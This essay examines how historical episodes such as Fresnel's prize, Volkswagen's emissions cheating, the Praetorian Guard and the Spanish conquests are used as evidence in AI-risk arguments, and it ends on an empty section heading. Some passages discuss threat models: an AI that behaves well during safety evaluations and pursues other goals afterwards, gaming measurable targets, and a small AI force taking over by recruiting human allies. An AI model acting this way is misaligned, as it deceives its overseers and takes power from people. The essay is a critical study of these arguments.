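# Historical technological episodes as evidence or illustration in arguments about AI risk

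## What would make a past case evidence

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite older technologies, because the harms they disagree about lie mostly in the future and older technologies have a record that anyone can look up. Their examples include the atomic bomb and the attempts to put it under international control, the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, accidents at nuclear and chemical plants, and the decades that factories took to switch from steam to electric motors. Writers who think AI is dangerous and writers who think the danger is exaggerated both use such cases, and the latter often cite past panics over harms that never happened.

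People who cite a past case in this way usually rely on a *model of AI risk*, a claim about how AI will develop or cause harm that is general enough to imply expectations about other technologies. One such model is "Important technologies tend to arrive in sudden leaps." An opposing one is "Industries take up new machines slowly enough for safety rules to keep pace." A past case can either explain such a claim or test it. An episode from nineteenth-century optics is a good example because philosophers of science have used it both to explain claims and to test them.

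In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for an essay on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles. Most physicists then followed Newton in thinking light was a stream of particles, but Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered an essay that treated it as a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who held to the particle theory, worked out that if Fresnel was right, a small opaque disc should cast a shadow with a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. In the usual telling, this settled the matter, and philosophers told the story to illustrate the general claim that a theory earns more credit for predicting something nobody has seen than for explaining what everybody already knew.

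Bolinska and Martin point out in *The Tragedy of the Canon* that a story's details hardly matter when it only illustrates a claim. Someone who already accepts the claim on logical grounds could have invented the story. But in 1989 the philosopher John Worrall asked whether the judges had given extra weight to the prediction drawn from Fresnel's wave theory. The prize citation did not mention the wave theory and praised Fresnel's experimental techniques and methods of calculation. The particle theorists on the committee went on believing in particles, at least for some time. The judges were most impressed by how simply Fresnel accounted for the behavior of light passing a straight edge, which was already known. The claim that successful predictions deserve extra weight lost its best-known support, and a later philosopher, Schindler, found it "ridiculously hard to find any historical evidence"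 for it.

The usual telling uses Poisson's bright spot as an *illustration*, a case that makes a model clear or vivid but whose failure would leave the model standing. Worrall treated it as *evidence*. A finding is evidence for a model when it is more probable if that model is true than if its rival is. The claim about prediction would have gained support if the judges had written that the spot changed their minds, but it lost support because they wrote nothing of the kind.

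A past case can also be an *existence proof*, a single case showing that something can happen. An existence proof refutes the claim that something never happens, but it doesn't show how often it does. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1997) illustrates the difference with great white shark attacks, which are often lethal but explain very few deaths because they are rare. The same paragraph of history can serve as illustration, existence proof or evidence, and authors seldom say which they mean.

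### Six jumps in twenty

Suppose two people disagree about how often technologies improve in a sudden jump, which matters for AI because a jump would leave little time to react. Under model A, 10% of technologies show a jump, and under model B, 40% do. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any pair. The two people agree on what counts as a jump, then draw 20 technologies at random from a list they both accept and find that six show one.

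The probability of exactly six jumps in 20 independent draws, when each has probability *p* of being a jump, is 38,760 × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)¹⁴, where 38,760 is the number of ways to pick six items out of 20. So:

- under model A: 38,760 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.0089
- under model B: 38,760 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6¹⁴ ≈ 0.124
- B against A: 0.124 / 0.0089 ≈ 14

Six jumps would be unlikely under either model, with two expected under A and eight under B. What matters is the likelihood ratio. Six jumps are about 14 times as probable under B as under A, so the finding multiplies a person's prior odds in favour of B by 14. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 93% confident in B. Someone who began by thinking A ten times as likely as B should now favour B by only 1.4 to 1. Two reasonable people can therefore see this strong evidence and still disagree.

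Each jump multiplies the odds on B by four (0.4 / 0.1), and each steady technology multiplies them by two thirds (0.6 / 0.9). The six jumps alone would multiply the odds by 4,096, but the fourteen steady technologies reduce that factor to about 14.

If B's advocate instead skips the random draw and presents six technologies he picked because they show jumps, the probability that all six show jumps is 1 under both models. The ratio is then 1 to 1, so the list gives no reason to favor either model. A reader who mistook the six for a random sample would compute a ratio of 4,096 to 1 from the same facts. The list does show that jumps happen, but A's advocate never denied that.

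Whether past cases are evidence therefore depends on the *selection rule*, the procedure (stated or not) by which someone chose them. The rule is rarely as crude as picking only winners, but a subtler one can still mislead. Suppose model A is true, so that ten technologies in every hundred show a jump. A historian comes across six of those ten, because jumps make good stories and leave good records, but only nine of the other ninety, because steady improvement is tedious to read about. Six of the fifteen technologies in her collection (40%) show a jump, which matches model B's figure exactly, even though she has not cheated. The same question about selection applies to real collections, such as the dataset of technological jumps that the research group AI Impacts compiled.

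Drawing past cases at random also requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a complete list of technologies. It is unclear whether the jet engine would be its own entry or part of aviation. When someone applies a historical frequency to AI, the *reference class* is the set of past cases they group AI with. Two people who agree on every historical fact could still get different frequencies because one groups AI with weapons and the other with office equipment.

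Unlike the six hand-picked cases, the random sample also allows a *refuting condition*, which is a finding, stated beforehand, that would count against the model. With 20 draws, four jumps favour A by about 2.6 to 1, and five favour B by about 2.3 to 1. B's advocate could therefore have said before looking that four or fewer jumps would count against B.

### Pitt's dilemma and the replies

Arguments from history almost never use a random sample, and instead rest on one case told at length, or two or three. Philosophers of science have worried about this for decades, since they too like to support general claims about how science works with a few good stories. Joseph Pitt's *The Dilemma of Case Studies* (2001) states the worry most sharply. If a philosopher picks a case because it exemplifies his point, the case doesn't support the point, since he may have fitted the history to it. If he starts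 with the case instead, it is unreasonable to generalise from one case "or even two or three." Pitt concludes that even very good case studies are "at best heuristics", and that at worst they give people the false impression that history is on their side.

Pitt also thinks the trouble starts before anyone generalises, since there are no agreed criteria for what a case is or where it begins and ends. The usual advice is to put a case in its context, but he lists sixteen contexts for Galileo, among them the Counter-Reformation, the Medici court and a personal struggle to support his family. Concepts also change over time. The meaning of "observation" had to broaden a great deal to cover both Galileo looking through a telescope and a space probe sending back coded pictures of Jupiter's moon Io. Pitt's remedy is much longer history, which would follow a whole set of connected concerns from its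 origin to its end, though he doubts that even this would serve any philosophical purpose.

Pitt was writing about science rather than forecasts, but his argument seems to apply to forecasts too. He says that learning from the past is only as good as the analogy between past and present, and *Thinking through Historical Cases*, a post from a University of Turku project, applies the problem of case studies to thinking about the future. "Control" of a stock of uranium and "control" of a piece of software may differ in meaning as much as the two kinds of observation do.

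The calculation about jumps suggests that both halves of the dilemma are a little overstated. Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz, in *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, restate the worry about chosen cases as one about selection bias, and selection biases the evidence only to the extent that it depended on the case's outcome. A case picked because its archives are good, or because it was the first of its kind, could still have turned out either way. A single case can also be informative, since one technology drawn at random that showed a jump would favour model B by 4 to 1. That ratio assumes a random draw, though, and Pitt's objection still applies to that assumption.

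Hasok Chang's *Beyond case studies* (2007) abandons the idea that philosophers should treat history as a stock of evidence for generalisations. Chang prefers to speak of "episodes" rather than "cases", and of the concrete and the abstract rather than the particular and the general. Nobody can tell a story without abstract notions such as "observation" or "justified", so a historian who draws a lesson from an episode may only be spelling out what she put into it. Sometimes, though, the available notions fail, and she has to make a new one. Chang's example comes from the history of the thermometer. Scientists needed a thermometer to check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, but they didn't yet have one. They presumed that an untested method was valid, and the inquiry they built on it eventually allowed them to correct that presumption. Chang named this process "epistemic iteration".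 A new notion must then be supported by argument and prove useful in telling other episodes, and it becomes general only once people have applied it widely.

This is a good account of how one well-studied episode can give a theorist of AI risk a concept worth trying elsewhere. One episode doesn't show how often the pattern occurs, though, and the concept can make an argument circular. If a writer describes the early atomic age as a "race" and then concludes that powerful technologies lead to races, the conclusion comes from the writer's choice of word.

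Jutta Schickore moves further away from testing. In a 2011 paper that Bolinska and Martin discuss, she rejects what she calls the confrontation model, in which philosophers supply theories and historians supply the facts to confront them with. She sees the work as interpretation, in which a scholar starts with provisional concepts and a first judgement about which parts of the record are noteworthy, then adjusts each to the other until they reach an equilibrium. This is probably a fair description of good historical thinking, but it is risky for a forecaster, because someone who may adjust both the concept and the case can nearly always make them fit. In *Scenes from a Marriage* (2018), Raphael Scholl tries to keep the testing but make it less naive. He argues that confrontation should be a repeated back-and-forth in which concrete cases refine abstract descriptions, rather than a single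 comparison of a fact with a theory.

Bolinska and Martin (2019) give the most useful reply here in *Negotiating History*. They grant that people choose and interpret cases to suit themselves, but say this problem is not unique to history, since experimenters can cherry-pick data too. In both fields, they say, the remedy is care and colleagues who produce counterexamples. They propose that a case can serve as evidence on a question once it is "canonical" for that question, meaning that the factors at issue give a reasonably complete causal account of its outcome.

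Their main example is Arthur Eddington, whose measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse are famous for confirming Einstein's theory of gravity. John Earman and Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Eddington and his collaborator Frank Dyson had thrown out a good part of the observations. Others suggested that Eddington did so because he was a pacifist who wanted to restore scientific ties with Germany. We can learn about how scientists weigh evidence from this episode if he dropped data because he had reason to distrust an instrument, as other historians hold, but not if he would have reported the same result whatever the photographic plates showed. Anyone using the episode as evidence therefore has to establish whether the outcome would have been different had the observations been different.

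A case in which a country abandoned a promising machine bears on whether societies can deliberately hold a technology back, but only if the country stopped out of restraint. If it stopped because the machine cost too much or did not work, the case is about budgets or engineering.

Still, a relevant case may not be typical, and Bolinska and Martin claim to show only relevance. In *The Tragedy of the Canon*, they also worry that whole fields have built up their familiar examples haphazardly, and that cases often became standard for reasons that had little to do with their suitability as evidence. Retelling a case also adds nothing to anyone's understanding of it, however many authors do it. Historians of technology have their own objections to the selective use of cases.

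### Demonstrating a theory and testing a cause

Sociologists who compare revolutions and empires met the same difficulty, though they had more cases. Skocpol and Somers (1980), in *The Uses of Comparative History in Macrosocial Inquiry*, found that their colleagues used the name "comparative history" for quite different methods. In one, which they call the parallel demonstration of theory, an author sets out a theory and then goes through several histories to persuade the reader that it fits each. Their model example is Jeffery Paige's book *Agrarian Revolution*. Paige first presents a theory of conflict between rural classes and supports it with statistics on 135 agricultural export sectors in 70 countries. He then turns to Peru, Angola and Vietnam, each of which illustrates a different part of the theory. Vietnam, for instance, illustrates how socialist revolution grows out of sharecropping.

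Macro-causal analysis, by contrast, resembles testing a hypothesis with several variables. According to Skocpol and Somers, parallel demonstration applies a theory to cases one by one, while macro-causal analysis compares the cases with each other to infer causes. They take an example from S. N. Eisenstadt's book on bureaucratic empires, most of which is parallel demonstration. Eisenstadt argues that two conditions were necessary for such an empire to arise, and he cites societies that had only one of them and failed to become empires. Including these failures makes his argument a test, because he could not have learned whether either condition mattered by looking only at successful empires that had both.

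Much historical writing about AI risk, on both sides of the debate, applies one theory to several similar cases. An author who shows that competition preceded an accident in five industries has shown that a theory about competition fits those five industries. To test the theory, the author would also need to examine industries with fierce competition and no accidents, and industries with accidents and little competition.

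Parallel demonstration can still be done well or badly, and Paige does it better than Eisenstadt because he gives the reader more of each case. Paige tells his three histories in full, and Skocpol and Somers remark that a sceptical reader can therefore use them against him. Somers had published such a critique with Walter Goldfrank the year before. Eisenstadt splits his empires into fragments and uses each one to illustrate the part of his theory it suits, which leaves a sceptic little material for a critique.

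Skocpol and Somers also describe historians who compare cases to show what is peculiar to each, as Clifford Geertz did with Islam in Morocco and Indonesia. In arguments about AI, this interest in particulars usually takes the form of a *disanalogy*, a difference between the past case and AI that may stop the lesson from carrying over. There are always differences, so naming one proves little. Van Evera defines an antecedent condition as something without which a cause works weakly or not at all. Sunshine makes grass grow, for example, but only if some rain falls. A disanalogy weakens the argument when it means that AI lacks an antecedent condition that was present in the past case. The fact that uranium is a metal and AI is software matters if control of the bomb depended on having a scarce material to guard, but it matters much less for a claim about how frightened governments behave.

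### How one case can count

Detectives can learn a lot from a single case, and Van Evera borrowed from their work in naming two kinds of test. A *hoop test* is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive. If the suspect was outside the city on the night of the murder, he is cleared, but being in the city doesn't convict him, because a million other people were there too. A *smoking gun test* strongly supports a hypothesis that passes it but barely weakens one that fails. Finding the suspect over the body with the gun in his hand all but convicts him, while failing to find him there hardly clears him, since most murderers leave the scene.

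Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests can both be expressed as likelihood ratios. In a hoop test, a clue might turn up 99% of the time if the hypothesis is true and half the time if it is false. Finding the clue favours the hypothesis by only about 2 to 1, while its absence counts 50 to 1 against. In a smoking-gun test, a clue might turn up 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 0.4% of the time if it is false. Finding it counts 50 to 1 in favour, while its absence counts only about 5 to 4 against.

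Suppose someone claims that a government dropped a technology because it feared accidents. The officials who made the decision must then have heard of the accidents, and archival records showing that they had not would refute the claim. A private minute in which the minister gives the accidents as his reason would come close to proving it, though how close depends on how far one trusts ministers' minutes. Where the documents are doubtful, either test gives only weak evidence for or against the claim, and the dispute over Eddington's plates shows that careful people can disagree about documents for a very long time.

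Such tests establish why something happened once. Using that finding to assess a general model takes another step, and the easiest way is to look for a refutation. If a model implies that no state *ever* gives up a weapon it could build and use, then one state that did so refutes it. It doesn't matter if the critic went looking for a counterexample, because "never" covers every case. But cherry-picked cases can't establish how often something happens. People on both sides of the AI debate slip from showing that something has happened to claiming that it generally does.

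Defenders of a model can answer a contrary case by amending the model. They may say that the weapon was not really useful, or that the state did not really give it up. Some amendments are honest improvements. After Worrall, for example, many philosophers moved to the view that a theory earns special credit for explaining facts that its author did not use in building it, whether or not anyone knew them beforehand. This is a different claim, and it can also be tested, since a historian can check which facts Fresnel used. An *escape clause* is a qualification that lets a model survive any contrary case. "States never give up a weapon that is truly useful" has one if the only sign that a weapon was not truly useful is that a state gave it up. Van Evera's requirement that a theory state its antecedent conditions guards against this, because a condition recorded before the search for cases cannot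 be adjusted to fit the results.

### Four questions

A reader can put four questions to any argument that brings a past technology to bear on AI, whichever side it favours.

1. What does the model predict about technologies other than AI? If nothing follows about them, the past case can only illustrate.
2. How did the author choose the cases? It matters most whether he knew how they came out when he chose them, and what happened to the dull ones.
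3. What would have counted against the model? The best answer is a refuting condition that someone wrote down before looking. Failing that, one can ask what the opposite finding would have looked like, and whether the model's holders would have accepted it.
4. What did the model's holders do with contrary cases? They may have given the model up, or narrowed it in a way that a historian can check. They may have reached for an escape clause, or never mentioned the cases at all.

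## Lists of past disasters and lists of past false alarms

Many arguments about AI risk are lists of past cases. People who think AI is dangerous list events in which something similar went wrong, and people who think the danger is overblown list fears that came to nothing. Each side can see that the other's list is flawed because whoever compiled it knew how every case had turned out before including it.

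The economist James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives an unusually full list of disasters. It describes thirteen ways artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause a catastrophe, and pairs each with episodes from history, business or biology. These range from the Spanish conquest of Mexico to a fungus that takes over the nervous systems of ants.

One of the thirteen risks is that people will give AI systems control of important things as if they were hiring loyal contractors. Miller offers ten precedents, nearly all about soldiers. Augustus set up the Praetorian Guard to protect the emperor, and its officers eventually realised that nobody could rule without them. They murdered the emperor Pertinax when he tried to discipline them, and they once auctioned the throne. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, raised them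 in barracks and made them the sultan's personal slaves, so that this corps, the Janissaries, would have no other loyalties. This worked for generations, but then the Janissaries grew rich, formed ties in Istanbul, killed sultans who wanted reform and blocked the modernisation of the army, until Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

Another risk is that testing AI systems will favour the ones that are best at hiding what they do. Miller's first precedent for this is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The car ran cleanly during the test and polluted far more on the road. Miller thinks this is very close to an AI model that behaves well in safety evaluations and pursues a different objective when it infers that the evaluation is over.

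He cites Soviet factories when discussing the risk that a system will pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people wanted. Planners set quotas in tons of nails, and factories made a few huge, useless nails. When planners counted shoes, factories made large numbers of flimsy children's shoes.

Miller wants to answer people who dismiss AI risk as fearmongering because no superintelligence has ever existed. He says his cases show that the worries "track recurring failure modes in our world", and he grants that AI won't replay any of them exactly. This aim is modest, and I think most readers would agree that the list achieves it. A single case of each kind is enough to show that hired protectors can turn on their employer and that passing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

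But Miller also makes claims about how often things happen. He writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that they must first grab power, and he opens each of his thirteen sections by saying that superintelligence or its development carries a significant risk of catastrophe. His use of Knight Capital, a trading firm, shows how easily one example can lead to a general claim. In August 2012 faulty software lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff watched. Miller says this "invalidates the assumption that human supervisors can reliably intervene" in such processes. It does show that they can't always intervene, but to judge how reliable they are, we'd also need to know how many runaway trading programs staff have switched off in time, and those cases rarely make the news.

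### Coffee and other false alarms

The list of past false alarms usually includes overpopulation and global cooling, and often marijuana or violent video games. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote about a version he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too.

He first responds that people have also worried about things that did happen, so the arguer needs to say why AI is more like coffee than like those things. He found that this reply surprised people, including people whose intelligence he respected, so he tried to work out what better argument they might have in mind.

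People who list past false alarms may mean that most technologies don't go wrong, or that prophecies of the end of the world have always failed. Neither claim explains why they include coffee. The first also doesn't explain why they include global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies. The second doesn't fit the warnings about overpopulation, which predicted a great many deaths rather than human extinction. Events that killed enormous numbers of people have happened, such as the Black Death and the Second World War.

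Alexander also considers whether coffee could serve as an existence proof that warnings can be mistaken. Such a proof would refute someone who is absolutely certain that AI will be disastrous, but very few people are. He doubts that it should make everyone else much humbler, since a person who is confident of losing the lottery has no reason to change his mind when he hears that somebody won.

The coffee example may instead be meant to remind readers of other panics they have heard of. But tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin would remind them of dangers people worried about too little. For the reminder to support the argument, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander says that showing this lies somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and that insisting on it would rule out most of what people say in arguments.

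Alexander gets closest to a valid version of the argument by considering how evidence adds up in ordinary disputes. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If that person went looking for Russian strengths, the tanks are almost no evidence, because any army is good at something. If they came across the fact by chance, it is slight evidence, like checking one randomly chosen feature of the two armies. Similarly, the coffee scare would be slight evidence if it had turned up in an impartial survey of past scares instead of being picked by hand. Alexander adds that even a fairly drawn example would count for little beside everything else we know about what is dangerous.

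A better false-alarm argument would therefore need a list of warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcomes. A historian could, for example, take every hazard that a government's scientific advisers raised in one decade and count how many came about. The count would be evidence about how far to trust such advisers. Producing it would be hard, though, for two reasons that the coffee example helps to show.

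A historian listing past false alarms would have to decide what counts as one. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared coffeehouses would breed revolution. People who met in coffeehouses did help to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. The warning was therefore at least partly true as a claim about politics, though false as a claim about health.

A second problem is that lists of false alarms can include disasters that were averted because people acted on the warnings. Scientists warned that certain chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the worst did not happen. A careless compiler would count this as a false alarm, when it is closer to the opposite. People usually cite false alarms to argue against taking precautions, so they can't use cases in which precautions prevented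 the disaster.

A count would also show how often serious warnings came true, and a low frequency might not be reassuring. If one warning in twenty came true, an opponent of AI regulation could accurately cite nineteen false alarms, but a 5% chance of catastrophe would still be a good reason to spend a lot of money on avoiding it.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes a more systematic approach than either kind of list. He collects reference classes that might give a starting estimate of the risk from generally superhuman AI. To his knowledge, nobody had attempted this before, largely because such AI has no real precedent. Choosing the classes still takes judgement, but readers can compare several of them and ask how much the estimate depends on the choice, which they can't do with a list of scares.

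### The same test for the disasters

Alexander asked about the Russian tanks whether the speaker had gone looking for facts on one side. Miller did so openly, as his stated aim is to assemble a catalogue of precedents for harm. He gives no rule for choosing them and names no finding that would have counted against his argument. His ten cases of hired power include none where the hired force simply did its job. He could have included Louis XVI's Swiss Guards, hundreds of whom died defending the Tuileries palace in 1792, or the Swiss Guards whom popes have employed for centuries. In a comment under *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses."

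The length of the list shouldn't count for much either. Cancer, plantation slavery and factory farming each appear under two different risks. Miller also says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, which could probably help someone produce an equally long list of loyal bodyguards.

Still, Miller's list is better than the coffee argument in one important way. Alexander compares the coffee argument to saying that somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, and therefore AI is a fish. Coffee and AI have nothing in common in that argument except that people worried about them. The Praetorian Guard and a powerful AI system share a proposed mechanism: an employer can't enforce a contract against a force stronger than everything else he controls. The reader can ask whether that mechanism would apply to AI.

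A historian could also test this mechanism. If Miller is right, rulers should have faced more revolts when their hired troops were stronger than their own guards, and more still when they stopped paying those troops. The test would cover every foreign contingent in one state's records, including the obedient ones. If strong contingents rebelled no more often than weak ones, that would count against him. The Janissaries' history suggests what such a study might find. They were obedient for generations and became rebellious after they had acquired money and local ties. That suggests watching whether AI systems acquire resources and supporters of their own, though a comparison of two periods in the history of one corps is weak evidence for a general rule.

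Some of Miller's cases also count against his gloomier conclusions. He warns of outcomes that would be "permanently catastrophic for us", but in three of his ten cases the employer lost control for a time and got it back: Carthage eventually defeated its mercenaries, Mahmud II got rid of the Janissaries, and the Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023 stopped short of the city. Miller could reply that a superintelligence would not give anyone a second chance. That may be true, but these cases don't support it.

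### Rutherford and the conquistadors

Alexander noticed that he had once accepted an argument similar to the one about coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks AI is dangerous, likes to recall that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. Alexander had found this a good warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But a hostile reader could paraphrase it as "People were wrong about one thing, so they may be wrong about another."

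Rutherford's mistake shows that leading experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, though they have been right about perpetual motion machines. The mistake is a fair reply to someone whose whole case against superintelligence is that eminent researchers have ruled it out. It doesn't help against someone who gives a reason why superintelligence can't be built, because then we have to examine that reason.

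Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses single cases to argue, more ambitiously, that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even when its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people, within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

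The word "occasionally" limits Kokotajlo's claim. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months later, he describes the view he was opposing as a simple model of takeover, in which an AI starts out in a laboratory with very little money and so could defeat the rest of the world only if it had some god-like advantage. He offers the conquistadors as counterexamples. If their story is accurate, they refute the general claim that a small force needs a god-like advantage to take over a large society, even though he chose them because they won.

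Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by saying that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He had also never heard of Afonso until he guessed that there must be a third case and went looking. That guess was a kind of prediction, but he was searching for successes, so finding a failed expedition would not have counted against it. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. How worried we should be that a small force will win depends heavily on those failures.

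A more serious objection is that the force may not have been small. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that attacked the Aztec capital in May 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of the total, and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000. One reader of the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, objected to treating the local people as a single group, because Mexico contained many peoples looking for allies against each other and against the strongest power in the region. The reader also pointed out that the Spanish worked through local elites for years afterwards and kept the existing systems of tribute.

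On this account, Mexico's strongest power fell to a coalition of its enemies that was about as large as its own army and included some Spaniards, who were useful. That is consistent with the simple model of takeover. Kokotajlo could say that he had allowed for it, since in his essay he already credits the conquests largely to diplomacy, and in the talk he describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. The disagreement is then about how the Spaniards came to rule their allies. If Cortés achieved that by cunning in a few years, the case supports Kokotajlo's warning about an AI that recruits human factions, but if it took generations and depended on later arrivals from Spain, the case is much less like a sudden takeover.

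A sceptical commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a later post by Kokotajlo, wrote that Cortés and Pizarro destroyed new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and did much less well against the more fragmented Maya. He added that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan. Kokotajlo replied that if this wasn't conquest, then Alexander didn't conquer Persia either. He cared about when the losers lost their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the consequences took a century to arrive. This definition is sensible for someone worried about AI, but it makes the conquest much harder to date, because a historian would have to judge when resistance became hopeless.

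Disease is the other rival explanation. After Matthew Barnett and another reader pressed the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay, limiting the lesson to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three large books on the subject. In the later post, before reading a nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, he wrote down what he expected to find and how confident he was, because he knew how easy it is to read a lot of facts as support for what one already thought. This precaution is very unusual in this literature, and it gives some reason to doubt that he withdrew the caveat just to protect his model from a contrary case.

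The results were mixed. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and he did, because Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before it arrived. He was 60% confident he would find textual evidence that disease helped the Spanish keep control afterwards, and probably didn't find any. His essay had proposed strategic and diplomatic cunning as the missing explanation for the conquests. He had thought it 65% likely that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but his eventual answer was "Unclear". The explanation fit Peru better, since Pizarro had interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

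This isn't a strong test. Kokotajlo marked his own answers, one commenter called his criteria vague, and another complained that such an old history book was a poor guide. But anyone can mark the questions again using a better book, which isn't possible with an ordinary list of precedents.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett later wrote a general critique of the analogies used in discussions of AI risk, such as comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and the Terminator. He accepts that these can explain or illustrate an idea, but objects that people mistake them for arguments. He says they leave audiences thinking that someone has a detailed and credible model of how future AI will behave, when often nobody does.

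Barnett also thinks people choose analogies to fit their conclusions. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a carefully raised animal can become dangerous, but he sees no reason to think it is a better guide than the retriever to how AI will turn out. He says that anyone using analogies to support a probability should search for all the relevant examples, including those that give the wrong impression.

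A reader replied that the retriever was the more selectively chosen example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of the species on Earth. Barnett answered that people don't selectively breed chimpanzees, whereas developers do select AI systems for good behaviour by repeatedly adjusting them during training. This exchange seems more useful than either animal analogy. The reader appealed to how often domestication succeeds, and Barnett to a feature of how it works. Both can be investigated, and the discussion is now about selection for good behaviour and how well that behaviour lasts.

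Most of the objections to Barnett's critique defended analogies as a way to reach the many people who can't follow an abstract argument about something that doesn't exist yet. Some readers added that writers who use a short, vivid comparison have usually also produced a long technical explanation that doesn't need it. One researcher said that he used analogies only as shorthand and could restate each of his own in something like computer code. Another thought it a mistake to police comparisons at all, arguing that nobody objects when a physics textbook compares an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, because the textbook is making one specific point.

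This defence is good when it is true. It implies that the writer would be just as confident without the chimpanzee analogy. That makes the analogy an illustration, which Barnett says he doesn't object to. But then the writer can't also treat having many analogies as support, or complain when an opponent calls them unconvincing. Miller's essay is hard to defend this way because its precedents are its main contribution. It cites technical papers for the mechanisms and relies on history to make them credible.

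Barnett's critics also applied his complaint to his own writing. To explain his expectations, he had written that AIs would be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles. One reader said that this made them sound like children and was reassuring for that reason alone. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument. He had, but the reader also had a point, because a picture of a chimpanzee or a child can affect people even when they know it is not an argument.

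### When AI is said to be different

Someone who dislikes a precedent can always say that AI is different. *But AI is different*, a 2026 essay, argues that the case for catastrophic AI risk depends on this reply. According to the essay, when a sceptic offers a historical reason to think the risk is overstated, the other side imagines a future system so capable that the comparison no longer holds.

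The essay describes three ways of exempting future AI from comparison with past technologies. One is to say that superintelligence falls outside every reference class, and another is to say that enough intelligence would get round any obstacle. The third relies on vague descriptions of the future system, which let people attribute to it whatever difference their argument needs. The author objects that these differences are deduced from a concept of intelligence, not observed. People often exempt today's AI as well, so no present evidence could count against their claims either. According to the essay, this is why people who share the same facts can give estimates as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5.

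The reply is an escape clause if someone uses it that way. But it would be very strange if AI differed from earlier technologies in no way that mattered, so the reply must have a legitimate version too. For example, someone might argue that AI won't cause lasting unemployment because earlier machines didn't. One possible answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would take every job anyway. Another is that displaced workers recovered because people still beat the machines at other tasks, and that AI may eventually leave no such tasks.

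The second answer is a reasoned disanalogy, because it includes both the condition that produced the good outcome in the earlier cases and a reason the condition might fail this time. It would lose support if AI systems improved for years and displaced workers kept finding well-paid work that the systems couldn't do. The first answer can't be tested until a sufficiently intelligent system exists. If such a system then left some jobs to people, defenders of the answer could say that the system wasn't intelligent enough.

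It also helps to check whether a person applies the difference between AI and past cases to precedents on both sides. Someone who says that a superintelligence is too unlike anything in history for past false alarms to matter can't then cite Cortés without explaining why the difference undermines only the first comparison. The explanation may be that Cortés is meant to show how a small force gains allies, which perhaps depends little on what the force is made of. Sceptics could likewise dismiss any comparison with weapons or epidemics by saying that "AI is only software", so they need to say which feature of software prevents the harm.

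*But AI is different* has trouble meeting its own standard. It states that arguments of this form have a poor forecasting record, but establishing a record requires a list of such arguments that includes the successes, and the essay doesn't supply one. Without that list, it repeats the false-alarm argument, replacing people who feared coffee with "people who said this time was different". The essay also observes that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have access to the archives, and infers that armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. That seems right, but it applies equally to a prediction that AI will be safe.

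One reader of the essay replied that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it could do all human intellectual work, because AI has a plausible way of doing that work and technologies like electricity and television never did. He saw no real alternative to conceptual argument for judging the chance that AI will disempower people, and he recommended humility about the results. He may be right about all of this, but anyone who takes this view should stop citing frightening precedents as evidence of that risk.

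## Sudden jumps in past technologies as a test of sudden AI progress

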